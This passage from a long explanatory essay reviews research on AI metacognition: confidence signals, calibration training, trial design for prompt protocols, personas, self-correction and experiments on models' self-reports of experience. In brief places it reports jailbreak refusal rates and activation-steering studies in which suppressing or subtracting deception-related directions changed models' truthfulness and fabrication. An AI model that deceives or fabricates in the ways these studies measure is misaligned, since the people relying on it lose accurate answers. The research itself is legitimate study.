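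The monitor can also work on a related model it wasn't trained on. A Gnosis component trained on the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.93 at judging the mathematics answers of a 4-billion-parameter relative, compared with 0.96 for a component trained on the larger model itself. It had evidently learned signs of error that the two models share. These results don't rule out the possibility that an unmodified network monitors itself. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an ordinary Llama model instructed to favour the user adopted an outside suggestion more often as its internal conflict increased, with the rate rising from 39% to 53%.

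### Training a model to say that it doesn't know

Training can build the signal into the model's own output. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, added one token to the vocabulary, meaning "I don't know", and continued training the model on ordinary text. Normally, training pushes the model towards the token that actually comes next. In their method, whenever the model's top guess is wrong, part of the target moves to the new token:

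target = (1 − λ) × correct token + λ × "don't know" token  
λ = ½ × (1 − probability of the correct token ÷ probability of the top guess)

Suppose the text reads "Paris is the capital of", and the model gives "France" a probability of 0.2 and "Germany" 0.5. Then λ is ½ × (1 − 0.2/0.5), or 0.3, and the training target puts 70% of the probability on "France" and 30% on the new token, which signals ignorance. When the model's top guess is right, λ is zero, and a separate penalty discourages any probability on the new token. No one has to label which questions the model finds hard.

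After this training, Mistral-7B answered fewer trivia questions but was right on 72.5% of those it answered, up from 52.0%. It still answered 52.0% of all the questions correctly, so it avoided many errors with almost no loss of correct answers. On a harder set about less famous subjects, precision rose from 35.5% to 78.1%, but the share of all questions answered correctly fell from 35.5% to 20.5% because the model withheld many answers it would have got right. A simpler method, which discards answers that the original model gives a low probability, reached similar precision on the trivia questions (70.4%) but answered only 41.1% of all the questions correctly.

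A model that writes the "don't know" token both signals uncertainty and declines to answer. A harness can also detect the token and send the question to a person. Training connects the token to likely error. *Catch Your Breath* (2025), which trains a similar token together with pauses for extra computation, had to raise the token's starting probability artificially so that the pretrained model could produce it at all. A prompt can also tell a model to write "UNSURE" when in doubt, and the model may do so sensibly, but it then relies on whatever link between that word and error it learned in earlier training.

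Reinforcement learning can shape a stated confidence in a similar way. Training for reasoning often gives a model one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, which makes a confident guess as good as a cautious one. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues had the model state a confidence q after reasoning, and subtracted a penalty for misjudging it:

reward = c − (q − c)², where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one

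A right answer given with confidence 0.9 receives a reward of 0.99. A wrong answer receives −0.81 at confidence 0.9 and −0.04 at 0.2. If the model's chance of being right is p, its average reward is highest when its stated confidence q equals p, and that maximum is p². Training on this reward therefore favors both reporting confidence accurately and answering correctly more often.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a logarithmic penalty, which also rewards honest confidence, could let a model score higher by writing nonsense with zero confidence. An honest model with a 50% chance of being right would average about 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, while the nonsense would score exactly 0. The squared penalty removes this incentive because it never exceeds 1.

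Damani and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while their version improved it substantially and kept accuracy high, including on types of questions not in the training data. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach to confidence the model states during its reasoning as well as at the end.

The reward calculation uses the model's confidence score only during training. Training makes the score more reliable, but unless the model has also learned to act on it, someone still has to add a procedure that uses it. Damani and colleagues did so by weighting several sampled answers by their stated confidence, which improved accuracy further.

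### What the metacognitive state vector computes

Ricky Sethi, a computer scientist at Fitchburg State University, leads a project that combines scores obtained by prompting with a good deal of code. *Do LLMs Dream of Electric Emotions?* (Sethi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) defines a "metacognitive state vector" of five scores, from 0 to 100, for emotional response, correctness, familiarity, conflicting information and the importance of the problem. A group of language models uses the scores to decide whether to answer quickly in parallel or take turns deliberating, and which of them should act as critic, expert or another role.

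The paper gives each score a formula. The one for correctness is:

correctness = α₁F₁(logical consistency) + α₂F₂(factual accuracy) + α₃F₃(contextual appropriateness)

The formula is a weighted sum of the functions F, with weights α that add up to 1, but it doesn't define the functions themselves. Building a function that measured the factual accuracy of an answer would solve most of the problem, and Sethi and colleagues don't supply one. Their worked example starts from scores they assign by hand, and they report no experiments.

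*Implementation of a Metacognition Framework for Self-Awareness and Self-Regulation* (Courchaine, Sethi and Qiu, 2026) describes the first working version, which uses prompts for monitoring and code for much of the control. The program asks Meta's Llama 3.2 for the five scores, which are therefore "self-reported". Code then averages the scores across models, compares them with thresholds to choose the fast or slow mode, and uses a standard matching algorithm to spread roles such as critic and expert across the group.

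That makes the vector more than a role-play protocol, because the scores can change what runs. The design sets how strongly each model's output reaches its neighbours by putting a weighted sum x of the model's five scores through 1 / (1 + e^(−x/10)). In the worked example, an unsure critic has 30 for correctness and 80 for conflict, while a confident expert has 90 and 20. With the weights that Sethi and colleagues suggest, the sums come to 54.0 and 54.5, and the final strengths to 0.9955 and 0.9957, so the two models would have almost the same influence on their neighbours. An evaluator who only checked that the formula existed would miss this. The weights are only illustrative, and others would separate the two models.

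The direction of a rule is also worth checking. Sethi and colleagues define an uncertainty signal as 1 minus the correctness score, then write that low values should trigger deliberation, which would make the models deliberate when they were most confident. The project's web page, *METIS*, states the rule sensibly, with low confidence as the trigger.

The same page calls the vector "a quantified measure of the LLM's cognitive state". Sethi (2026), in *Artificial metacognition*, an article for general readers, says more exactly that the vector turns a model's qualitative self-assessments into numbers. Sethi adds that extensive testing is the next phase. So far, Courchaine and colleagues have demonstrated the program on three questions. It answered "What is the capital of California?" in fast mode and chose slow mode for a question about how a signal-processing algorithm works and another about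 whether people use 10% of their brains. A rule that sent only "What is" questions to fast mode would have sorted them the same way.

Sethi and colleagues state that they do not claim to have shown metacognition in the human sense. They present the vector as a control framework for allocating resources, which is a fair description of what they built. To meet the functional standard, they would still have to show that the self-reported scores are valid and that the slow mode improves the answers it is used for.

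### Overwriting the number

An evaluator can test whether a signal controls anything by changing it and watching what happens next. Consider a program that retries when confidence is below 0.6:

```
answer, confidence = ask_model(question)
if confidence < 0.6:
    answer, confidence = ask_model(question)
return answer
```

A tester can pause the program after the first line, overwrite the number the model reported, and let the program continue. Changing 0.9 to 0.2 must trigger a second call to the model, and changing 0.2 to 0.9 must cancel the retry. If either change has no effect, the program is not using the number as its developer describes. Because the branch is ordinary code, one run in each direction is usually enough.

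The replacement has to cross the threshold, since changing 0.9 to 0.7 would alter nothing here. Testing a classifier like the one Cao and colleagues fitted requires a wider range of values, because its decision depends on two scores together. The evaluator should also track every copy of a number. In their harness, the program gives the confidence score to the classifier and, on a retry, pastes it into the next prompt, so the score can affect both the code and the model. Changing one copy at a time separates the two effects.

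A role-play transcript has no code branch to inspect, so the test has to be statistical. An experimenter can stop the conversation right after the model writes "My confidence in 790 is 0.9" and make a second copy in which the figure is 0.2. The original figure must be removed everywhere in the second copy, including from any written reasoning that the program feeds back to the model. Chat windows seldom allow such edits, but they are easy with an open-weight model run locally. The experimenter then has the model continue from each copy many times with the same settings, and someone who doesn't know which copy each continuation came from counts how often the model adds up the invoice again.

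Suppose the model re-adds the lines in 22 of 100 continuations of the copy with 0.9, and in 34 of 100 continuations of the copy with 0.2. The difference is 12 percentage points, but its standard error is about 6, so chance could plausibly explain it. If the rates stayed the same over 400 continuations of each copy, the standard error would fall to about 3 and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

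For comparison, changing an irrelevant figure, such as the invoice's reference number, shows how much any edit disturbs the model. If the transcript also says "I have checked this twice", the model's response may depend on those words rather than the number, so a second version should change the words as well.

A large shift would support the protocol, because it would mean that the written confidence affects what the model does next. The prompt would then have set up a form of control, though a looser one than code provides. No shift would mean that the written confidence has no such effect, though the model might still be checking its work in another way, such as re-adding every invoice whatever confidence it states.

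The swap test covers only the step from signal to action, not where the signal came from or whether it is any good. If the program replaced the model's confidence with a random number between 0 and 1, the loop would still retry below 0.6 and pass the test. This matters in practice because signal quality varies between models, and the same code would run just as reliably around any of them. Of the nine models that Cao and colleagues examined, only Sonnet 4.6 passed all their checks of signal quality, and they judged that Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, gave no usable signal.

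Shuffling the confidence scores among questions, while keeping the loop and the number of retries the same, can show whether the scores are useful. If accuracy stays the same, the scores were not helping the program choose where to retry. Cao and colleagues ran a similar test on the 100-question subset, retrying at random with the same average number of attempts. A single attempt got 44.0% right, random retries 45.7% and the full harness 47.0%. More than half of the small gain therefore appeared without any confidence signal. The remaining 1.3 points could easily be chance, since the 95% interval for the harness ran from 37% to 57%.

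The confidence scores still picked out answers that were more likely to be right. When the harness accepted a first answer, that answer was right 76.7% of the time, against 42.6% when the program stopped at random. It is less certain whether retrying the doubtful answers beats retrying at random, because Cao and colleagues made that comparison only on the small subset.

The swap test also shows only that the action changes, not that the change helps. A low score may reliably trigger a revision that makes a right answer wrong, as many of the revisions in Zhang's experiments did. If monitoring inside a network leaves no number in the text to overwrite, the evaluator has to change the hidden states instead.

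## Comparing a protocol with a plain prompt

A company considering a protocol mainly wants to know whether more of its invoices will be processed correctly. It can run the same invoices with and without the protocol and count the wrong totals. If the protocol reduces errors, the reason is harder to identify, because a long prompt changes several things at once. It explains the task in detail, gives the model a character to play and makes the model write more before answering. Any of these could explain the improvement.

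### The arms of a trial

An arm of a trial is one way of running the task. To find out which ingredient matters, the company needs to compare the full protocol with five other arms:

| Arm | What the model gets | What the arm helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| No protocol | The invoice and a clear, ordinary request | That the model does as well without help |
| Plain steps | The protocol's checks in everyday words, with no character or ritual | That the steps alone produce the gain |
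| Character alone | Clara and the Latin declarations, without the checks | That the persona alone produces it |
| Filler | Text as long as the protocol's, with no bearing on the invoice | That any extra text would do |
| Repeated attempts | The ordinary request several times, with a vote on the total | That extra computing alone produces it |

A matched control is a comparison prompt that lacks the feature under test but has the same length, number of steps and amount of computation. A prompt with only the plain steps can serve as a matched control for the ritual language if it takes as many turns as the protocol and requires as much writing.

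Four conditions cover every combination of steps and character: no protocol, the plain steps, the character alone and the full protocol. Suppose the error rates are 30% with no protocol, 20% with the plain steps, 30% with the character alone and 20% with the full protocol. The steps then account for the whole gain, and the company can remove the Clara character. If the full protocol instead reduced errors to 12%, the character would be helping, but only in combination with the steps.

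The plain prompt used for comparison has to be a good one. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated a constrained writing task on which an earlier self-correction method had seemed to improve a model's drafts. With the original prompts, self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1, but the feedback prompt contained instructions missing from the first prompt. When Huang and colleagues added those instructions to the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 before self-correction and 75.1 after it.

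Filler text can change results. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that dots or numbers placed between a question and its answer raised accuracy in open-weight models, while the same filler before the question did not. Kimi K2.5, told not to reason in words, solved 28.7% of small systems of equations without filler, 39.2% after writing 25 dots, and 45.8% after writing 25 counting tokens. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) found gains of up to 12 percentage points from some symbols, but severe losses in most models from more than 64 padding tokens. A trial should therefore put the filler where the protocol puts its text and try more than one kind. A model that already reasons at length in writing may gain much less from filler.

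A majority vote over repeated attempts is often the hardest baseline to beat. If a model gets each invoice right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote over five attempts is right about 84% of the time. Errors fall from 30% to 16%, slightly more than the 43% reduction that Spezia claims, without any self-examination. In practice voting helps less, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes on the same invoice.

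The experimenter sets the number of attempts by adding up everything the protocol makes the model read and write, including any hidden reasoning. Counting this way can reverse a result. Huang and colleagues had copies of GPT-3.5 debate school mathematics problems, a method that earlier work had promoted. A single response was right 76.7% of the time. A debate that used six responses reached 83.2%, slightly above the 82.5% for a vote over three, but a vote over six reached 85.3%. With nine responses each, voting reached 88.2% and debate 83.0%.

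### Pairing, blinding and fixing the outcome

Invoices differ in difficulty, so every arm should get the same ones. Each invoice should get a fresh conversation, and the model version and settings should stay the same. Mixing the order of the arms helps keep a model update during the test from affecting one arm more than another.

Invoices that the protocol and the plain prompt both get right, or both get wrong, give no reason to prefer either. McNemar's test, a standard choice for paired results, uses only the invoices on which they disagree. If the protocol alone is right on 40 invoices and the plain prompt alone is right on 15, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about once in a thousand trials. Running 20 invoices 50 times each doesn't give 1,000 independent results, because a model that misreads an invoice once is likely to misread it again, so the analysis has to group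 repeated runs by invoice.

A short program can compare each final total with the correct one and treat every arm alike. If people have to judge the work, someone should first remove the Latin, the section headings and the model's remarks about how careful it has been. These reveal which arm an answer came from, and they may impress a judge regardless of the answer's quality.

The company should also choose its main outcome before the trial, such as the share of invoices with a wrong final total. A trial that tests five unrelated outcomes, each at the 5% level, has about a 23% chance of producing at least one false success. The company should also decide in advance how to handle awkward cases. In a chemistry trial, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) counted unfinished answers as wrong and fixed their list of backtracking phrases before they tested any intervention (*Distillation, Self-Training,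 and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*). Without such rules, an experimenter can drop the failures that occur when a long protocol runs out of room, or keep adding phrases until the count looks impressive.

### How many sessions a trial needs

The power of a trial is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. With separate groups and one scored task per session, the number of sessions needed in each arm is roughly:

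n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 corresponds to testing at the 5% level and the 0.84 to a power of 80%. If the plain prompt gets 30% of invoices wrong, a 43% reduction would bring errors down to 17.1%:

n = 7.84 × (0.210 + 0.142) ÷ 0.129² ≈ 166

Detecting a fall from 30% to 25% would take about 1,250 sessions per arm, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the gap. With 28 sessions per arm, as many as Spezia ran per model, a trial would detect the fall from 30% to 17.1% only about one time in five.

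Finding which part of the protocol causes the gain usually takes more sessions than detecting the gain. If plain steps reduced errors to 20% and the full protocol reduced them to 17.1%, the company would need about 2,800 sessions in each of those two arms to detect the difference. Comparing the protocol with five arms also increases the risk of a false positive. One simple remedy is to test each comparison at the 1% level, which raises the 166 sessions to about 247.

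Pairing can reduce these numbers considerably. Let b be the share of invoices that only the protocol gets right, and c the share that only the plain prompt gets right. The number of invoices needed is then roughly:

n = 7.84 × (b + c) ÷ (b − c)²

If b is 8% and c is 3%, errors again fall by five points, but about 345 invoices are enough, each run once in each arm. The reduction in sample size depends on how often the arms agree, which a small pilot can estimate.

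### Metacognitive Prompting and its successors

*Metacognitive Prompting Improves Understanding in Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhao, 2024), first posted in 2023, presents an early protocol with five stages. It prompts a model to understand the input, make a preliminary judgment, assess that judgment critically, confirm a decision and explain it, and rate its confidence in the result. Wang and Zhao tested the protocol on Llama 2, PaLM 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with ten sets of language-understanding tasks. They report that it consistently beat existing prompting methods, including chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out its reasoning step by step.

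Chain-of-thought is a fairer comparison than a bare question because it also makes the model write out its reasoning. But the five stages also make the model review its answer, so the gain could come from ordinary rechecking. Liu and colleagues observe that papers often use the word "metacognition" for this kind of reflection and revision.

*Improving Commonsense Reasoning and Reliability in LLMs Through Cognitive-Inspired Prompting Frameworks* reports similar gains on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Its best results came from metacognitive prompts that also contained worked examples. A matched control would need the same number of examples but no metacognitive instructions.

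*Think²* uses three stages taken from the psychologist Ann Brown. In planning, the model restates the task and outlines an approach. In monitoring, it tracks its intermediate results and looks for errors as it works. In evaluation, it checks the answer against the task and the plan. The paper compares this prompt with a direct request, chain-of-thought and Wang and Zhao's five stages, on two models of about 8 billion parameters. Llama-3-8B has no special training for long reasoning, while Qwen3-8B reasons in writing before it answers. Some of the accuracy figures, in per cent, were:

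| Model and task | Direct request | Chain-of-thought | Five stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, school mathematics | 80.7 | 78.0 | 74.3 | 69.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, correcting flawed reasoning | 52.9 | 75.0 | 74.9 | 68.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, predicting a program's output | 5.3 | 25.6 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, school mathematics | 91.7 | 90.9 | 88.4 | 91.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, correcting flawed reasoning | 79.0 | 82.2 | 82.6 | 82.6 |
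| Qwen3-8B, predicting a program's output | 55.5 | 55.8 | 56.5 | 55.9 |

The three stages lowered Llama's score in school mathematics by 11 points. *Think²* attributes the drop to the overhead of following the format, which distracts a small model from the problem. However, the stages improved Llama's correction of flawed reasoning by 15 points over the direct request, though chain-of-thought improved it by 22. Qwen handled the extra structure much better.

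The full results cover six tasks for each of the two models. The three stages beat the five stages six times, lost five times and tied once, which makes it hard to argue that basing the stages on Brown's theory made the difference.

The paper's claim of a threefold rise in successful self-correction comes from a separate study, in which volunteers judged 580 pairs of Qwen's answers. Qwen corrected its initial error in 12 of 24 cases with the three stages and in 7 of 43 with the comparison prompts. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 43 cases combine quite different prompts. Qwen corrected 1 of 20 errors with the direct request and 3 of 12 with chain-of-thought. The difference between the three stages and chain-of-thought could easily be due to chance. The study did not include Wang and Zhao's prompt.

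Excluding ties, the volunteers also preferred the three-stage answers for self-awareness in 84% of pairs. They did not see the prompt's name, but they could see the separate phases. Self-awareness was also judged partly by how explicitly the answer monitored itself, which the prompt had told Qwen to do. The preference shows that Qwen followed its instructions and that readers liked the result, but it is much weaker evidence that Qwen knew more about its own errors.

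*Think²* had no filler arm and no vote over repeated attempts. It also limited each answer to 2,048 new tokens, which may have cut off some of Qwen's longer reasoning. It therefore did not test how the protocol compares with a plain prompt given equal compute.

### Whether a character improves accuracy

Clara has no job title, but many protocols begin by telling the model that it is an expert. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve performance and found that some had never tested the model without one. It then tested nine open-weight models on 27 sets of questions in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge.

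Calling the model an expert in the right field helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. When Gemma-2-27B played a narrow specialist, it did worse on 22% of tasks and better on only half as many.

Irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, did more harm and could reduce accuracy by almost 30 percentage points. This figure overstates the usual drop because Luz de Araujo and colleagues took the worst result among several names or colours for each task. It is still a reason to be wary of giving a bookkeeping model emotions and childhood memories.

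Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* that even relevant expert personas lowered accuracy on factual questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. Expert personas raised scores for writing and extracting information but lowered them for coding. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona strengthens what a model learned about following instructions at the expense of recalling facts.

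They also found that a "safety monitor" persona raised the refusal rate on one set of jailbreak attempts from 53.2% to 70.9%, whereas Lu and colleagues saw some other roles lower refusals.

In two models that had learned to reason from another model's long solutions, almost any persona improved answers in reasoning, coding and science, whatever the persona's field. Hu and colleagues conclude that the added text produced most of the gain and that the expertise hardly mattered. This is the most useful result for a trial, because an evaluator who had tested only a persona whose expertise matched the task would have attributed the gain to the expertise.

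*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared four prompting conditions on 1,140 open-ended questions across 38 expert roles. Role prompts did best on requests for advice and in medicine and psychology. The plain prompt did better on explanations in finance, law, science and technology. The paper concludes that personas mainly change the character of an answer and do not broadly improve capability. An invoice total has no tone or structure to improve, so the company should expect less benefit from a persona than someone who wants sympathetic advice should.

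### Whether written self-checks change answers

Huang and colleagues tested in 2023 whether models could correct their reasoning without outside feedback. Earlier papers had reported large gains, but their programs checked each answer against the answer key and stopped once it was right, so a right answer could never be revised into a wrong one. With the key, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.9% to 84.3% on school mathematics. Without it, two rounds of review lowered accuracy to 74.7%. On commonsense multiple-choice questions, one round lowered accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%. The wrong options in that test often look plausible, so asking for a review may have pushed the model towards one of them.

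The wording of the request strongly affected accuracy. Llama 2 initially scored 62.0% on the mathematics problems. After one round, its score fell to 43.5% with a prompt to report serious problems, and to 58.0% with a prompt to verify the answer and explain.

More recent models revise better. In tests that included checkable logic puzzles, Stav and colleagues found that self-correction improved the pooled results of five models on every benchmark. DeepSeek V3.1, for example, went from 35.3% to 47.0% on open-ended reasoning questions. But individual models sometimes did worse. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. In the word game Codenames, it replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell. Stav and colleagues compared one answer with two or three rounds of work but did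 not test a vote among several answers using the same amount of computing, so extra computing may explain part of the improvement.

Models trained to reason at length write "wait" and "let me check" without any protocol. *First Try Matters* found that these checks rarely changed an answer. Across eight models, the text written after the first complete answer took up 17% to 48% of tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. These figures exclude any mistakes that a model catches before its first answer.

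The same paper reports an experiment in which two models learned from correct solutions cut off after either one or six candidate answers, with equal amounts of training text. Training on the versions with more reflection raised final accuracy by about 4 points. These examples of self-checking mainly improved the models' first answers, which accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, while later corrections accounted for only 0.3 points.

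d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, searched more than a million reasoning traces for changes of strategy partway through, often marked by a word such as "wait". They found one in about 6% of traces. Across three kinds of task, a small Qwen model was right in 2.6% of traces with such a change and 16.4% of traces without one. The pooled figures are misleading, because most of the changes occurred in sliding-block puzzles that the model almost never solved. In mathematics alone, accuracy was 14.4% with a change and 32.7% without.

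That gap shrinks to about 8 points when d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compare attempts at the same problems. The remaining gap doesn't show that changing strategy does harm, because a model that has gone wrong is more likely both to start again and to fail.

Running the model again with a sentence telling it to reconsider worked better, raising accuracy in mathematics from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right answers wrong. In crosswords, it corrected 5,380 answers and made 5,004 wrong, so the changes nearly cancelled out. Gains were larger where the model's next-token probabilities had shown more uncertainty, so a harness could use those probabilities to decide when to ask for a second pass.

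The mathematics result rests on 320,000 pairs of answers, but these come from only 500 problems, repeated across training stages and settings. All the cues that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tried also called for reconsideration. A neutral sentence in the second pass would have helped separate the effect of the cue's meaning from the benefit of an extra turn.

There is other evidence that models can correct themselves. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in models' written reasoning. The models, including ones with no training for long reasoning, often corrected the errors, sometimes explicitly and sometimes without comment. A prompt might therefore help models make better use of an ability they already have.

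In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that most checks after an answer were superficial. They then took 62 cases in which self-correction had failed and prompted the model for richer reflection, and it got 43 of them right. Because every case had started as a failure, the score could not have fallen. Rerunning the same 62 cases with an ordinary request would show how many a plain retry would correct.

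Aneesh and colleagues included this kind of control in their chemistry trial. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict the product of a chemical reaction, and compared each added instruction with a run without one. Telling the model to consider alternatives made phrases such as "let me reconsider" 2.4 times as frequent, without improving accuracy. Telling it to think more lengthened its reasoning from 488 to 651 tokens on average, also without improving accuracy. Someone who read only the transcripts would have thought the model was more reflective. Taking a vote over nine answers did improve accuracy substantially.

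They also compared negative feedback with a neutral request to review the answer. When they told the model it was wrong, whether or not it was, it abandoned 22% to 32% of its right answers, compared with 3% to 6% after the neutral request. It repaired only about 6% of its wrong ones. A protocol that tells a model to find its mistake may have the same effect. This model was a narrow specialist trained on solutions with very little backtracking, so a general-purpose model may respond better.

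### What a better score leaves open

If the full protocol beats all five other arms in a large, blind trial, the company has found a useful prompt and should probably use it. It should repeat the trial when it changes models, because the three stages in *Think²* lowered Llama's mathematics score and left Qwen's almost unchanged.

The trial would not show how the protocol worked. The protocol may have reminded the model that the total must include tax, or led it to add every line twice. Or it may have led the model to use some internal signal of doubt about the figure 790 when deciding what to recheck. All three would reduce the number of wrong totals, but only the last would require the model to use information about its own processing. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to change the signal of doubt without changing the invoice.

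The lack of a gain is also ambiguous, because the model may have had little room to improve. In tests by Stav and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro solved 97% of the logic puzzles on its first attempt, so no protocol could have added more than three percentage points.

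## Weighing what a model says about itself

The easiest way to find out whether a model used some internal sign of doubt about the figure 790 is to ask it. Role-play protocols do this at every pause, which produces answers that can be quoted as evidence. But a model's account of itself can change completely with the prompt. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) put eight questions to a small open model, OLMo 2, 25 times each. When asked only "Are you conscious?", the model said no 23 times. When told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it claimed to be conscious 19 times. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day 24 times, with details such as birdsong and a jog through a park.

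Most experiments on self-reports concern conscious experience. An evaluator can answer the narrower question of whether a model really checked an invoice, as it reported, without deciding whether the model is conscious. The experiments are still useful because they show how much a prompt can change a model's reports about its own processing, and which comparisons reveal the change.

### The "focus on focus" prompt

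Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, tested a prompt that resembles a role-play protocol with the characters and ritual removed. The prompt instructs the model to "focus on any focus itself", to stay with the present state, to avoid "abstract, third-person explanations" and to keep feeding its output back into its input. It never mentions consciousness. After the model writes a continuation, the experimenters ask what, "if anything, is the direct subjective experience" in the interaction. A second language model is given only this question and the answer, and classifies whether the answer reports an experience.

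Berg and colleagues compared this with three controls. One asks for a history of the Roman empire, with the same instruction to keep building on earlier output. Another asks for ideas about consciousness. In the third, the model gets only the final question. They ran 50 conversations per condition on each of seven models. The shares of answers that the judge counted as reporting an experience were:

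| Model | Question alone | Ideas about consciousness | Roman history | Focus on focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (each) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 100% | 22% | 82% | 100% |

For six of the seven models, the prompt clearly caused the claims. The rates also stayed high when Berg and colleagues reworded the prompt in four other ways.

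Claude 4 Opus's result is harder to interpret because the model scored 100% with no opening prompt at all. Berg and colleagues suggest that any mention of consciousness triggers a trained disclaimer in this model, and that prompts without the word don't. But the sample answers they print for the question alone are uncertain, and one ends "I genuinely don't know". They instructed the judge to count a failure to report an experience as a denial, so either the samples are atypical or the judge counted hedged answers as claims. Adding a second judge and a separate category for uncertainty would show which explanation is right.

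For the other models, the controls also don't rule out that the prompt's meditative style produces the claims of experience. Besides directing attention inward, the main prompt and all its rewordings keep the model in the present tense, forbid detached commentary and read like a guided meditation. In human writing, descriptions of sensations tend to follow such instructions, so a model may produce them too. A closer control would keep the meditation but direct it at a candle flame. If the model still reported experiences as often, the meditative style would explain the claims better than self-reference does.

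Berg and colleagues report two further results that they think count against this kind of explanation. In one, they asked models to describe their state in five adjectives. Different models gave more similar answers after the main prompt (an average similarity of 0.657, where identical answers score 1) than after the controls (0.587 to 0.628). They argue that independently trained models would not converge like this if each were only telling a fitting story. However, all the models had just read the same words, and four of the five adjectives Gemini 2.5 Flash gave ("Focused, Present, Recursive, Self-referential, Disciplined") echo words in the prompt.

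In the other experiment, the models wrote more about felt states when they reflected on paradoxes such as proving that 1 + 1 = 3. But the context still included the instruction to avoid third-person explanations, and the judge gave low marks to impersonal commentary.

### Turning role-play up and down

The most surprising result comes from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model whose hidden states researchers can change. Berg and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states into recurring patterns called features, each with a label summarising the kind of text in which it is active. They then steered the model, strengthening or weakening features with labels about deception and role-play while it wrote. After the "focus on focus" prompt, they asked the model whether it was subjectively conscious in that moment. The answer was yes in 96% of trials with the features suppressed,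 and in 16% with them amplified.

Berg and colleagues reason that if the claims were role-play, more role-play should have produced more of them. They conclude that, at face value, the models may be role-playing when they deny experience. The model also answered 817 questions about common misconceptions more truthfully with the features suppressed than with them amplified (44% against 20%). Suppressing the features did not lead the model to write more violent or sexual text, as it might have if suppression simply loosened safety training. Berg and colleagues do not claim that the models are conscious.

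One objection is that a feature's label describes where the feature is active, but changing the feature can have an effect that doesn't match the label. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) gives an example, using single directions in the hidden states instead of autoencoder features. Subtracting a direction taken from a model's own deceptive answers raised its average fabrication score from 6.2 to 20.4, while subtracting random directions gave scores between 4.1 and 10.5. The truthfulness result partly answers this objection for Llama, but it compares suppression with amplification, so amplifying the features may have made the answers worse without suppression making them better.

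With the control prompts, Llama never claimed experience, whichever way Berg and colleagues steered it. They read this as a sign that the effect is specific to self-reference. The result fits equally well if the self-referential prompt sets a meditative scene and the steered features affect whether the model stays in it or steps out with a disclaimer. Šekrst favours another possibility, which Berg and colleagues list among their limitations. The model may draw on human self-descriptions without representing this as a performance, and role-play features would then have little effect on its claims.

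Safety training may affect how much mind a model attributes to itself. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) describes an experiment that removed the direction in a model's hidden states associated with refusing harmful requests. The model's rating of its own mind rose from 2.17 to 4.77 on a ten-point scale, but its ratings also rose for technology (from 1.88 to 3.66) and for natural things other than animals (from 2.26 to 4.33). Since the model attributed more mind to almost everything, its higher self-rating probably doesn't reflect a discovery about itself.

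In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) suggest that suppressing the features may lead the model to believe it is conscious, by changing what it internally treats as true, rather than stop it from lying.

### A replication, and the trouble with denials

Kaiser and Enderby also tried a similar self-referential prompt on three open-weight models and asked them 51 yes-or-no questions about experience. The average probability of a "yes" about the model itself rose from 0.05 to 0.31 for Qwen3-32B, from 0.22 to 0.45 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.09 to 0.16 for GPT-OSS-20B. Most of the increase came from a few questions, such as whether the model can attend to its own mental states.

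The prompt also lowered the average probability of a "yes" when the same questions were asked about humans, from 0.96 to 0.68 for Qwen and from 0.96 to 0.62 for Llama. A prompt that makes a model less likely to say that humans have experiences has a broader effect than helping the model look inward. Berg and colleagues' controls could not reveal this because they changed the opening prompt but always asked about the present interaction.

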